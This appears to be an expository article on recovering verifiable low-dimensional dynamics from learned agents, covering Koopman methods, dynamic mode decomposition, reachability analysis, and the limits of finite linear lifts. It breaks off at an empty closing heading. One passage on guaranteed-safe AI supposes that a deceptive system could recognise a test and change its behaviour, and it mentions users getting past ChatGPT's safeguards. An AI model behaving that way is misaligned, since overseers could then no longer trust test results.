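# Recovering verifiable low-dimensional dynamics from the internals of learned agents

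## What is being recovered and what a proof would need

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds mathematical models of systems from records of their behavior. Researchers now apply it to neural networks that steer vehicles, play games or, in the case of language models, write text and call software tools. Such a network has anywhere from a dozen to many millions of internal numbers, called activations, which change as it acts. Researchers hope that a few variables with a simple law of motion account for most of that change. A formal verifier, a program that checks mathematically whether a system can ever break a stated rule, could then analyze the simple law when the network itself is too large or opaque to verify.

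### A network that balances a pole

*Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) describes a small agent trained to balance an inverted pendulum, a half-metre pole that falls over if left alone. Every 0.02 seconds, a sensor passes the pole's angle to a recurrent network, which keeps a memory vector of 16 numbers from one step to the next and returns a torque. The network never receives the angular velocity. The angle alone does not distinguish a falling pole from one swinging back up, so the network has to use its memory to combine angles from successive steps.

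The *policy* is the function that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. The 16 remembered numbers are the network's *hidden state*, a term that also covers any vector of activations a network computes at a given step. The pole and the network form the *closed loop*, in which the torque feeds into the pole and the angle feeds back into the network.

Recording one full run of 200 steps gives a table of 200 rows, each with an angle, a torque and 16 hidden numbers. The pole itself needs only two. Near the upright position, and with the constants from the experiment put in, its equations are

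x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + 0.02 x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = 0.39 x₁(k) + 0.73 x₂(k) + 0.53 u(k)

where x₁ is the angle, x₂ the angular velocity and u the torque. Angle and velocity are *state variables*: together with the torque they suffice to predict their own next values, and knowing the pole's earlier history adds nothing. One might hope that the 16 hidden numbers collapse in the same way into two, each a weighted sum of the sixteen, with one rule that takes these two and the newest angle to their next values and another that takes them to the torque. A simpler model of this kind, fitted to imitate the network or the closed loop, is a *surrogate*. (Gu and colleagues did not look for one, so the two-variable summary of their network is hypothetical.)

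The two numbers could be estimates of angle and velocity, but they could also be what control theorists call a co-state, which gives, for each physical variable, how much the value of the situation would change if that variable moved slightly. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that the hidden state of a recurrent policy can act as a co-state. A co-state has one entry per state variable, so the pendulum's would also have two numbers, and counting dimensions could not distinguish the two readings. The paper's experiments used hidden states that a special training term had pushed towards the co-state, so it remains open how often ordinary training produces the same result.

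A verifier starts from a set of states, say every angle and velocity within some small range, and computes the *reachable set*, which is all the states that the closed loop can enter from there within a given time. If the reachable set does not touch the forbidden region, no start in the range leads to a fall within that time. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for two carts in a system of springs and dampers, with four state variables. They trained one recurrent network with 4 memory units to imitate the carts and another with 8 to imitate an existing controller, then computed the exact reachable sets up to the fifth time step, with steps of 0.1 seconds. Their method can also produce larger sets that take less computation and are guaranteed to contain the true ones. If the larger set misses the forbidden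 region, so does the true set, but if it touches the region, the check is inconclusive.

The result is a *sound guarantee*, a statement proved for every state and input in a declared set. The calculation covers the two networks but does not bound how far the first one deviates from real carts.

Gu and colleagues obtained a sound guarantee differently, by working directly on all 18 numbers in the closed loop's state (2 for the pole, 16 for the memory). They proved that the size of the pole's state after k steps is at most c·ρᵏ times its initial size, for a constant c and a rate ρ fixed in advance. For the pendulum they chose ρ = 1, so the pole's state stays bounded but need not decay to zero. For a cart with a pole on top they chose ρ = 0.98, so the bound falls below 2% of its starting value within 200 steps. That makes upright rest an *attractor*, a set of states (here a single point) to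 which nearby trajectories converge. In five of the six tasks, controllers trained without the constraint diverged when started from some positions. So for a small network and a plant with known equations, the proof works on the full system without first recovering low-dimensional dynamics. The case for reduction rests on agents for which a full-system proof fails.

A *statistical guarantee* is weaker than a formal proof. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers a neural network controller that must keep a cart-pole's pole near upright and its cart near the origin for 228 steps. Conformal prediction uses sampled runs to set a threshold that a new run will stay within with a stated probability, provided the new run is drawn from the same distribution. The method doesn't need access to the network's internals, but it can't rule out failure from any particular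 starting state.

### Several things called "the dynamics"

The pole and the memory each have their own dynamics, and language models add more. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. This vector, which every layer reads and adds to, is called the *residual stream*. Papers use "the dynamics" for all of the following processes.

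| Process | One tick of time | State | What else enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment under the agent's actions | One action | Physical or simulated quantities, such as angle and velocity | The actions |
| Recurrent memory | One observation | The hidden state | The observations |
| Transformer, layer to layer | One layer | The residual stream at every token position | Nothing, but each layer has its own law |
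| Language model, token to token | One generated token | The whole context | The random draw of the token |
| Language model, sentence to sentence | One sentence | The whole context, recorded less often | All the draws within the sentence |
| Language-model agent, turn to turn | One tool call or reply | The context and the state of the outside world | Tool outputs and users' messages |

The first row does not require access to the network's internals. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (2026) fits a linear model to the recorded states and actions of agents playing CartPole, a simulated version of the same balancing task. Such a model describes the behavior an agent produces, and two agents with quite different internals could share it.

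In the second row, the hidden state alone does not determine its future. Its update has the form h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)), and the observation o(t) depends on the environment, which the agent's last action has changed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, therefore treat the environment's state and the hidden state as one joint state. In their mazes and video games, the hidden activity of trained policies settled into limit cycles, which are ring-shaped attractors. They attribute these cycles partly to the environment, because each new episode returns the agent to the same conditions and so drives its memory periodically. An attractor found in the activations may therefore be a property of the agent and environment together, and the network might not show it in isolation.

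The state x changes from layer to layer according to x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)), where ℓ is the layer number and the function f_ℓ differs between layers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes layers, generated tokens and training steps as three "clocks" in a language model. On the training clock, the state is the model's weights, which do not change while a finished agent acts. The layer clock stops after 6 to about 100 steps. Because attractors describe long-run behavior, they have at best a short-run counterpart on the layer clock.

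Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, criticizes control papers for routinely conflating the layer process, which is deterministic and finite, with the token process, which is random and open-ended. Pakniyat's scheme also adds a switch for tool use. When the model emits a token that calls a tool, generation halts, an outside program runs, and its output jumps into the context as a block. These jumps come at irregular intervals, after ten tokens or after a thousand, so iterating a law fitted from token to token is not enough to describe how the system changes from turn to turn.

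### Why a transformer's last vector is not its state

Studies of language models often record a single vector, the residual stream at the newest token, in many cases at the last layer. This is a natural choice because the probabilities of the next token depend only on the final-layer vector. Unlike the pole-balancer with its memory, though, the model does not pass this vector to the next step. It passes on the sampled token and, inside the network, a store of *keys* and *values*, which are vectors that each layer has computed for every earlier token and that the attention mechanism consults whenever a new token arrives. Suppose a recipe and a court judgment have both reached a point where a comma is almost certain. The last vector needs to carry only that fact for the model to print the comma. The text after the comma depends on the ingredients or on the case, and the network can still retrieve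 those from the store.

The equation in *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) makes this exact:

(h(t), o(t)) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

Here h is the store, known as the key-value cache, x is the newest token and o is the final vector, which appears only on the left, as an output. Pakniyat proves that the cache is an exact internal state, because attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so later tokens never change the keys and values already stored. In GPT-2-small, an early model with 12 layers, the final vector has 768 entries, while the cache grows by 18,432 numbers with every token and reaches almost 19 million at the model's limit of 1,024 tokens.

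The text serves equally well as the state, since the model can recompute the cache from it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the sliding window of recent tokens forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one, but the newest token alone does not. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) states that any model that generates token by token from a finite window is equivalent to a Markov chain. Formally, such a model is a machine with finitely many states. GPT-2-small, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full windows, which is too many for any verifier to list.

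The choice of state also determines what one can claim about long-run behaviour. Pakniyat shows that a model that cuts its context to a fixed window and always picks the most likely token must eventually produce repeating text. Farid lets the context grow without limit, so the process never returns to an earlier state. A repetition loop then exists only in the projection onto recent tokens, which is consistent with Pakniyat's result about the text.

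Some evidence suggests that the working state is smaller than the formal one. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers as recurrent networks with an unlimited hidden state, then caps that state by discarding parts of the cache. On long-range tasks, the compressed models performed nearly as well as the full ones, in some cases with an eighth of the cache. This is encouraging for efforts to reduce a language model to a few variables, though an eighth of GPT-2-small's full cache would still be more than two million numbers.

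### Why a verifier needs help

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) explains that verification requires a model and a specification, and that its guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that a specification usually combines simple propositions about the state ("the robot is in the conference room", "this quantity exceeds that threshold") with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the pendulum, a specification could require that the angle always lie between −0.15 and 0.15 radians. Nobody can write the matching rule for the seventh hidden unit, because nobody knows what that unit represents. The problem is worse for a language-model agent, because there is no known way to express a rule such as "never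 send a private file to a stranger" in terms of activations. Exact verification also requires steeply more computation as the number of units grows. Recovering a handful of state variables, if the network has them, would provide a smaller model and meaningful variables for writing the specification.

Researchers disagree about how desirable such proofs are. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for them in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They ask for a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that certifies the system against the specification relative to the world model. Their argument starts from the weakness of testing, which can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release. Test results also carry over only if deployment resembles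 the test, and a deceptive system might recognise the test and change its behaviour. As a comparison, they note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but fewer than 0.4% per decade did once engineers had a deeper theory. Their framework does not require examining the network's internals, because a verifier may check outputs instead. But they count a mechanistic understanding of the system among the routes to stronger safety bounds than testing alone gives, and recovered dynamics would be one form of that understanding.

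Sceptics doubt that adequate models exist for agents acting in the real world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have known the practical limits of verification for decades and that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that using a world model still leaves the problem of showing that the model matches the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

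Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guarantee weakens quickly, and an error rate of one in a thousand reduces it to 37% over a thousand steps. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models of the world are possible. They may be right, but a verifier can't read a model buried in a large network, so the original difficulty remains. It is harder to dismiss their last argument, that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world and a world model at least makes them explicit. Those assumptions fit in two lines for a pole on a pivot, but an agent that deals with people needs a model of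 human behaviour, and they themselves doubt that such a model could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose that the verifier check a whole set of possible behaviours instead.

Reducing the agent to a surrogate adds a second match to establish, between the surrogate and the network. For the pole-balancer, one would record the 16 hidden numbers along with angles and torques over many runs, reduce them to a few coordinates, and fit a law of motion to those. A law that predicts new runs well may still rest on coordinates the network doesn't use, so one must also change a coordinate in the running network and check whether the torque changes as the law predicts. The surrogate describes what the network does only if it passes this test. The final step is a proof about the surrogate. Extending that proof to the agent requires a bound on the gap between the two, valid at every state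 the proof covers.

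## How Koopman methods turn nonlinear dynamics into a linear model

Linear laws of motion are the easiest to analyze, because each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values. The pole follows such a law near its upright position, but the recurrent network that balances it does not, because it passes weighted sums through nonlinear functions at every step. Koopman methods look for new coordinates in which a nonlinear system moves linearly. In *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms*, Colbrook (2023) recounts that Bernard Koopman published the idea in 1931 for mechanical systems that conserve energy, and that fluid dynamicists developed the standard algorithm around 2010.

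### An operator that acts on measurements

Write F for the rule that takes a system's state x to its next state. An observable g is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as the pole's angle, the square of that angle, or the activation of the seventh hidden unit. The *Koopman operator* K turns g into a new observable, whose value now equals the value of g one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

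For a weighted sum of two observables g and h, this definition gives

K(αg + βh)(x) = αg(F(x)) + βh(F(x)) = α(Kg)(x) + β(Kh)(x)

which is what linearity means. F stays inside the brackets throughout, so the argument works however curved F is. Doubling an observable doubles its future value, even in a system where doubling the state would have a quite different effect.

A state has finitely many entries, but K acts on all functions of the state, and there are infinitely many of them. A usable model therefore needs a finite list of observables that is closed under K, meaning that the next value of each observable is a weighted sum of the current values of those on the list. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, call the set of all weighted sums of these observables an invariant subspace.

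An observable φ is an *eigenfunction* with *eigenvalue* λ if φ(F(x)) = λφ(x) for every x. After n steps, its value is λⁿ times what it was at the start, so with λ = 0.9 it shrinks by a tenth per step. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, whose angle gives the oscillation and whose size gives the decay if it is below 1 or the growth if it is above 1. If the size is exactly 1, the pattern persists. For example, a pair of eigenvalues with size 0.95 and angles of plus and minus 18 degrees describes a swing that loses half its amplitude in about 14 steps and repeats every 20 steps, or every 0.4 seconds at the pole-balancer's 0.02 seconds per step.

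An eigenfunction with eigenvalue exactly 1 keeps the same value along a trajectory, so that value can label where the trajectory will end. Mezić and colleagues show this for a version of the Duffing oscillator in which a particle moves with friction in a landscape with two valleys. They computed an approximate eigenfunction with an eigenvalue close to 1, and its sign at a starting point indicated which valley the particle would settle in. This was reliable only with large sets of observables and 10,000 recorded transitions, which is a lot for a system with two state variables.

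If a quantity g is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, g = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …, then its value n steps after state x is c₁λ₁ⁿφ₁(x) + c₂λ₂ⁿφ₂(x) + … . When the quantity is the whole state vector, each weight is itself a vector, called a *mode*, whose entries give how much the eigenfunction contributes to each state variable. Measuring a different quantity changes the modes but not the eigenvalues or eigenfunctions, which belong to the system.

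### An example with an exact solution

In the following system a prime marks the next value:

x₁′ = 0.9 x₁

x₂′ = 0.5 x₂ + 0.3 x₁²

The square makes it nonlinear. But the square has a simple law of its own, since (x₁²)′ = (0.9 x₁)² = 0.81 x₁². A list of observables that serves as a new set of coordinates is a *lift*. With the lift z = (x₁, x₂, x₁²), the system becomes z′ = Az, where

```
      0.9   0     0
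A  =  0     0.5   0.3
      0     0     0.81
```

This identity is exact, and it belongs to a family of examples in Mezić and colleagues. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015) give the general recipe in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*: when one variable decays linearly and a polynomial of it feeds into the other, the terms of that polynomial complete the list. They add that most nonlinear systems have no finite list that closes and also contains the state variables.

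The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, here 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. The eigenfunction for 0.9 is x₁ and the one for 0.81 is x₁². The one for 0.5 has the form φ = x₂ − c x₁². Its next value is 0.5 x₂ + (0.3 − 0.81c) x₁², which equals 0.5φ if 0.3 − 0.81c = −0.5c, so c = 0.3/0.31, or about 0.968.

From starting values x₁ and x₂, the second variable after n steps is therefore

x₂(n) = 0.968 · 0.81ⁿ · x₁² + 0.5ⁿ · (x₂ − 0.968 x₁²)

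If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 at the start, then x₂ rises to 0.3 after one step and 0.393 after two, stays at 0.393 after three, and then declines slowly to 0.117 after ten. The eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5 measures how far x₂ lies from the curve x₂ = 0.968 x₁², and this distance halves at every step. After ten steps less than a thousandth of it remains, so x₁ alone nearly determines x₂. One hopes to find the same kind of reduction, on a larger scale, in a network.

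The product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. In the example, x₁ has eigenvalue 0.9, so x₁² has eigenvalue 0.9² = 0.81, x₁³ would add 0.729, and so on without end. A long list of eigenvalues therefore doesn't show that a system has many state variables, since all of these come from x₁. The lift also uses three coordinates for a system that needs only two, so most points in the lifted space correspond to no state. Real trajectories stay on the surface where the third coordinate equals the square of the first. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021) plots this surface for a continuous-time version of the system.

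### Fitting the matrix and the lift to recordings

For a trained agent, we have recordings instead of two simple equations. *Dynamic mode decomposition* (DMD) fits a linear model directly to these recordings. The version that Colbrook describes as the workhorse has the following steps.

1. Place the recorded states side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and each state's successor in the same position in a matrix Y. One 200-step run of the pole-balancer gives two matrices of 16 rows and 199 columns.
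2. Compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the state space, and the diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, give the strength of the recorded signal along each.
3. Keep only the r strongest directions.
4. Form the r-by-r matrix Ã = UᵀYVΣ⁻¹, which advances the r retained coordinates Uᵀx by one step.
5. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Ã. With the eigenvectors as the columns of W, the modes are the columns of YVΣ⁻¹W.

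Without the truncation, the procedure finds the matrix A that minimizes the sum of ‖x(k+1) − A x(k)‖² over all recorded steps k. The user's main choice is r, the number of singular values to keep. *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* (Colbrook, Drmač and Horning, 2025) keeps every singular value above a set fraction of the largest. Weak directions often carry mostly noise, but Colbrook warns that they can matter for control. In a policy, a weak direction in the hidden state might determine the action.

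Colbrook used DMD with r = 47 to model simulated water flowing past a cylinder, where the state consists of velocities at 160,000 grid points. Fitted to 120 snapshots, the model predicted the next 880 with only slowly growing error. The flow had settled into a repeating cycle, which suits the method. Colbrook reports much more trouble with a chaotic system of just three variables, so the number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to model.

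Shalizi (2022), in the notebook *Koopman Operators for Modeling Dynamical Systems and Time Series*, suspects that DMD amounts to running an ordinary regression of each observation on the previous one and then reading off the eigenvectors. This describes the arithmetic correctly, and the three-observable example shows how such a regression can miss a nonlinear term. Suppose we fit DMD to single steps of x₁ and x₂, from starting points spread evenly over a square centred on zero. Over that square, x₁² is uncorrelated with both variables, so least squares returns x₂′ = 0.5 x₂ and the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. From x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the fitted model predicts that x₂ stays at zero, while the true value rises to 0.393.

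**Extended DMD** fixes this by lifting the states before fitting. The user chooses a dictionary of observables ψ = (ψ₁, …, ψₙ), evaluates it on every recorded state, and finds the matrix A that minimizes the sum of ‖ψ(x(k+1)) − A ψ(x(k))‖². This is still a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution. With the dictionary (x₁, x₂, x₁²) and noise-free data, three suitable transitions are enough to recover the exact matrix.

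The difficulty now is choosing the dictionary. Common choices are polynomials, sines and cosines, and bumps centred on data points. Brunton and colleagues suggest first running a sparse regression to find which terms occur in the law of motion, then adding those terms to the dictionary and repeating until it stops growing. Enlarging the dictionary can make predictions worse. Mezić and colleagues give an example using a system much like the one above, in which x₂′ also contains a sine and a small multiple of x₂². With the dictionary (1, x₁, x₂, x₁²), the worst relative error in predicting any weighted sum of the dictionary functions one step ahead is 4.8%. Adding x₂² raises it to 82.3%, because the next value of x₂² involves products that are not in the dictionary. Shalizi asks whether learning an infinite-dimensional linear operator is any easier than learning the finite-dimensional nonlinear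 map, and with a badly chosen dictionary it clearly isn't.

**Delay coordinates** help when the recordings omit part of the state. One stacks several successive measurements into a single vector and runs DMD on that. For the pole, whose sensor reports only the angle, eliminating the velocity from the two equations of motion gives

x₁(k+1) = 1.73 x₁(k) − 0.7222 x₁(k−1) + 0.0106 u(k−1)

so two successive angles and the earlier torque suffice. For nonlinear systems, a theorem by Floris Takens states that under certain technical conditions enough delayed copies of one signal reconstruct the attractor up to a smooth change of coordinates. The loss is the same as before. The user chooses the number of delays and their spacing, which need not equal the sampling interval.

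**DMD with control** separates a system's own motion from the effect of its inputs. The model is z′ = Az + Bu, where z is the state or its lift, and the fit minimizes the sum of ‖z(k+1) − A z(k) − B u(k)‖². The input u is the agent's action when modeling the environment, and the observation when modeling a recurrent policy's hidden state. The user must choose how the inputs vary during recording, which is easy to get wrong for trained agents. If the action is always the same linear function of the state, u = Gz, the data determine only A + BG, and infinitely many pairs A and B fit equally well. Telling A and B apart then requires perturbing the inputs. Mezić and colleagues generated their training data by driving their test systems with mixtures of sine waves.

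The form z′ = Az + Bu also assumes that a given input has the same effect in every state. In the three-observable example, the lifted model remains exact when the input is added to x₂. Adding it to x₁ instead turns the square into (0.9 x₁ + u)² = 0.81 x₁² + 1.8 x₁u + u², so the effect of u depends on x₁. A bilinear model, which includes products of z and u, can represent the 1.8 x₁u term but not u². When Mezić and colleagues simulated a motor that responds to its input through a strongly curved function, the linear and bilinear models had median rollout errors of about 0.27, compared with about 0.01 for models that also lifted the input.

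**Koopman autoencoders** learn the dictionary from data. Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, trained a neural network to find eigenfunction coordinates. In the usual design an encoder network ψ maps the state to lifted coordinates, a matrix A advances them, and a decoder network d maps them back. Mezić and colleagues give three losses, each summed over the data:

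- prediction, ‖ψ(x(k+1)) − A ψ(x(k))‖²
- reconstruction, ‖d(ψ(x(k))) − x(k)‖²
- multi-step linearity, ‖ψ(x(k+j)) − Aʲ ψ(x(k))‖², for j from 1 to a horizon H

The second loss is indispensable because an encoder that maps every state to zero reduces the other two to zero. Even with all three, training can favour a few very predictable patterns at the expense of the rest. *Information Shapes Koopman Representation* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this failure as mode collapse. The user chooses the number of lifted coordinates, the shape of the networks, the horizon and the weights on the losses. Cheng and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that adding coordinates does not reliably help here either.

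Interpretation also becomes harder. For any invertible matrix T, the coordinates Tz with the matrix TAT⁻¹ make the same predictions as z with A, provided the decoder undoes T. Individual learned coordinates therefore usually have no particular meaning, although the eigenvalues stay the same. Some designs also drop the single fixed matrix. *A Hybrid Framework for Efficient Koopman Operator Learning* (2025) describes one in which an auxiliary network computes the eigenvalues from the current coordinates. This suits a pendulum, whose frequency depends on how widely it swings, but the result is no longer one linear system.

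### What a verifier gains

We can check the stability of a linear system z′ = Az by computing the eigenvalues of A. If all of them have magnitude below 1, every trajectory decays to zero. In the three-observable example, the largest is 0.9. Because the lift is exact, this proves that the original nonlinear system also converges to the origin from every starting point.

Reachable sets also become easier to compute. A matrix maps a box or any other flat-sided region exactly to another flat-sided region, so a verifier can follow a set of states through many steps without accumulating approximations. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026) counts how many bounding operations this saves. To bound the state at step T in the original coordinates, a verifier must bound a nonlinear system and a nonlinear controller at every step. That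 takes 2T operations, and each one loosens the result. In lifted coordinates, the verifier bounds the encoder once and the decoder once, so a 200-step run takes 2 operations instead of 400.

The count depends on a controller that is linear in the lifted coordinates, which Nath and colleagues design. A trained neural policy is nonlinear, so it adds one nonlinear function per step back into the calculation. Keeping the full saving would require fitting a linear model to the whole closed loop, including the policy.

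Bak, Bogomolov and Duggirala (2021) point out in *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* that a simple set of starting states becomes curved after lifting, so standard linear tools do not apply directly. In the example, when x₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and x₂ = 0, the lifted states form an arc of a parabola. A box drawn around the arc also contains the point (0, 0, 1), which is impossible because the third coordinate must be the square of the first. From that point, the linear model carries x₂ up to 0.393 while x₁ stays at zero. No real trajectory does this, so the box may cause false alarms. Bak and colleagues developed the first reachability algorithm that works with the curved set.

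All of this concerns the fitted model. Nath and colleagues observe that earlier Koopman reachability methods gave guarantees only for the approximate lifted dynamics, so the true system could still be unsafe. They use conformal prediction to widen the computed reachable sets, which gives a statistical guarantee for the true system.

### One step ahead and many steps ahead

Papers often report how well a model predicts the next state from the current one. A small error shows only that the model is accurate for one step on states like those in the data, not that it stays accurate when run on its own output, as a reachability calculation requires.

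The three-observable example shows this gap. If the matrix entry 0.81 is changed to 0.95, the model still predicts x₁ and x₂ perfectly one step ahead, because in one step the error affects only the third coordinate. Starting from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model then predicts x₂ = 0.435 after two steps, when the true value is 0.393, and 0.399 after ten, when the true value is 0.117. By the tenth step the third coordinate is 0.60 while x₁² is 0.12, so the model has left the surface on which real states lie, where the two are equal.

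Mezić and colleagues had the same problem with the Duffing oscillator when they fitted three dictionaries to 25 recorded transitions. The polynomial dictionary had the lowest average one-step error in the state but predicted poorly over long stretches. Its large training loss was a warning sign. That loss includes errors in all the dictionary's functions, not just the two state variables.

Short time steps make the problem worse, because little changes in each step. If a quantity decays by 1% per step, predicting "no change" gives a one-step error of only 1%. Over the pole-balancer's 200 steps, however, the true value falls to 13% of its starting value, while the prediction stays at 100%. A one-step score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for predicting "no change".

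Two remedies are common, but both make verification harder. The first is to decode the predicted state and lift it again every few steps, as Mezić and colleagues did after every fourth step. This returns the prediction to the surface, but lifting is nonlinear, so the verifier loses some of the benefit of a linear model. The second is to train on many-step errors. Some of these methods fit a separate map for each number of steps ahead, which prevents errors from compounding, but the result is no longer a single matrix that can be iterated indefinitely.

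Long rollouts are the stricter test, but they don't suit every purpose. A controller that measures the true state at every step relies on its model only for short predictions. In a second Duffing experiment, with an outside force, Mezić and colleagues compared four models whose median rollout errors ranged from 0.52 to 1.06, a wide spread given that the valleys lie only 2 units apart. When they used each model in a controller that predicted 15 steps ahead and then measured the state again, the tracking errors agreed to within 0.2%. For the motor, the linear and bilinear models had nearly equal rollout errors, but the bilinear model's tracking in closed loop was almost 500 times worse because the feedback amplified its errors about the input. A model meant for a proof about an agent in closed loop therefore needs testing in closed loop as well.

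## When a finite linear model cannot be faithful

The three-observable lift closed because one variable decayed on its own and only fed into the other. Many systems have no such list of observables. A standard example has a single variable x:

dx/dt = x − x³

The system has rest points at −1, 0 and 1. It converges to 1 from any positive starting point and to −1 from any negative one, and it stays at 0 only if it starts exactly there. This makes it one of the simplest models of a device that stores one bit.

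To build a lift, begin with x itself. Its rate of change contains x³, so x³ must join the list. The chain rule gives

d(xⁿ)/dt = n xⁿ − n xⁿ⁺²

so x³ brings in x⁵, x⁵ brings in x⁷, and the list never closes. Control theorists call the infinite version a Carleman linearization, one of several approaches to exact embedding that *Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs* (2026) surveys. Cutting the list short works badly. If we keep x and x³ and drop x⁵, the linear model has growth rates of 1 and 3, and from x = 0.5 it predicts x = −21 after two units of time. The true value is 0.97.

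Other observables do better on part of the line. *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (Liu, Ozay and Sontag, 2023) uses y = 1/x² − 1, which obeys dy/dt = −2y exactly. For positive x, inverting this gives x = 1/√(1 + y). But y is infinite at x = 0 and has the same value for x and −x, so it gives a separate linear model on each side of zero, not a single model for the whole line.

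### Why several outcomes collapse into one

Liu and colleagues proved that no continuous finite-dimensional lift would work on the whole line. The *limit set* of a starting state is the set of states its trajectory approaches in the long run, such as a rest point or a cycle. Suppose that the region of interest is connected, that every trajectory stays bounded and away from any edge the region doesn't include, and that the limit sets are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Then every continuous lift into a finite-dimensional linear system sends all the limit sets to the same place. If there are two or more limit sets, the lift cannot be one-to-one, so the lifted coordinates don't determine the state.

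The reason is that bounded trajectories of a linear system that start close together stay close together. If F is a continuous lift, the trajectories starting at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on all converge to 1, so their lifted versions converge to F(1). The lifted starting points approach F(0), so the trajectory from F(0) must also converge to F(1). But 0 is a rest point, so that trajectory never moves, and F(0) = F(1). Approaching 0 from the negative side gives F(0) = F(−1). For the general case, Liu and colleagues use a theorem of Wacław Sierpiński, which rules out dividing a continuous path into countably many separate pieces that each contain their own boundary.

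The result covers the Duffing oscillator with friction and the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. A version for lifts learned from data applies to any continuous lift that keeps two limit sets apart, whether it is a polynomial dictionary or a neural-network encoder. If the sampling interval is short enough and the recorded states eventually fill the region, then beyond some sample size no matrix fits all the transitions exactly. The result rules out only exact fits, so a lift with a small error can still keep the limit sets apart. Liu and colleagues leave open how having several limit sets affects the size of that error.

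### The exceptions

A system with several isolated rest points can have a finite one-to-one linear representation, contrary to an earlier claim by Brunton and colleagues. *Learning Koopman Operators for Systems with Isolated Critical Points* (Bakker, Nowak and Rosenthal, 2019) gave a counterexample with a discontinuous lift. Kvalheim's *When do Koopman embeddings exist?* explains how he and Philip Arathoon then built, for any dimension above one and any finite number of isolated rest points, a system with a smooth one-to-one lift that includes the state variables. The theorem does not apply to these systems because some of their trajectories run off to infinity.

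A small example shows how this is possible. Take the linear system

du/dt = u,  dv/dt = −v,  dw/dt = 0

whose rest points fill the whole w-axis. Both w and the product uv stay constant along every trajectory, so a trajectory that starts on the surface uv = w² − 1 remains on it. The surface is connected, and it meets the w-axis only at w = 1 and w = −1. The motion on this curved surface is therefore a two-dimensional nonlinear system with two isolated rest points, and (u, v, w) is an exact linear lift of it. Almost every trajectory escapes, because u grows exponentially.

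Neither rest point attracts its surroundings, so this system could not store anything. This illustrates a theorem by Kvalheim and Arathoon. If a connected system has an attractor that does not draw in every state, then it has no continuous one-to-one linear lift, whether or not its trajectories stay bounded.

They also found necessary and sufficient conditions for a system with a single attractor that draws in every state. Apart from a technical requirement, there are two conditions. First, the motion on the attractor must consist of steady rotations, which includes standing still, going round a circle, and going round several circles at once. Second, each starting state must have a partner on the attractor with which it eventually moves in step, chosen so that nearby states have nearby partners. Stable rest points always meet these conditions. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization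 of asymptotically stable systems without hyperbolicity*, proved this for the whole basin (the set of states that lead to the rest point), however slowly the trajectories converge.

Only some limit cycles qualify. In polar coordinates, trajectories of the system dr/dt = −(r − 1)³, dθ/dt = r converge to the circle r = 1, but so slowly that the angle between a trajectory starting off the circle and any point moving on it grows without bound. Such a trajectory therefore has no partner on the circle, and the system has no linear lift. Chaotic attractors do not satisfy the rotation condition.

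### What this means for an agent's memory

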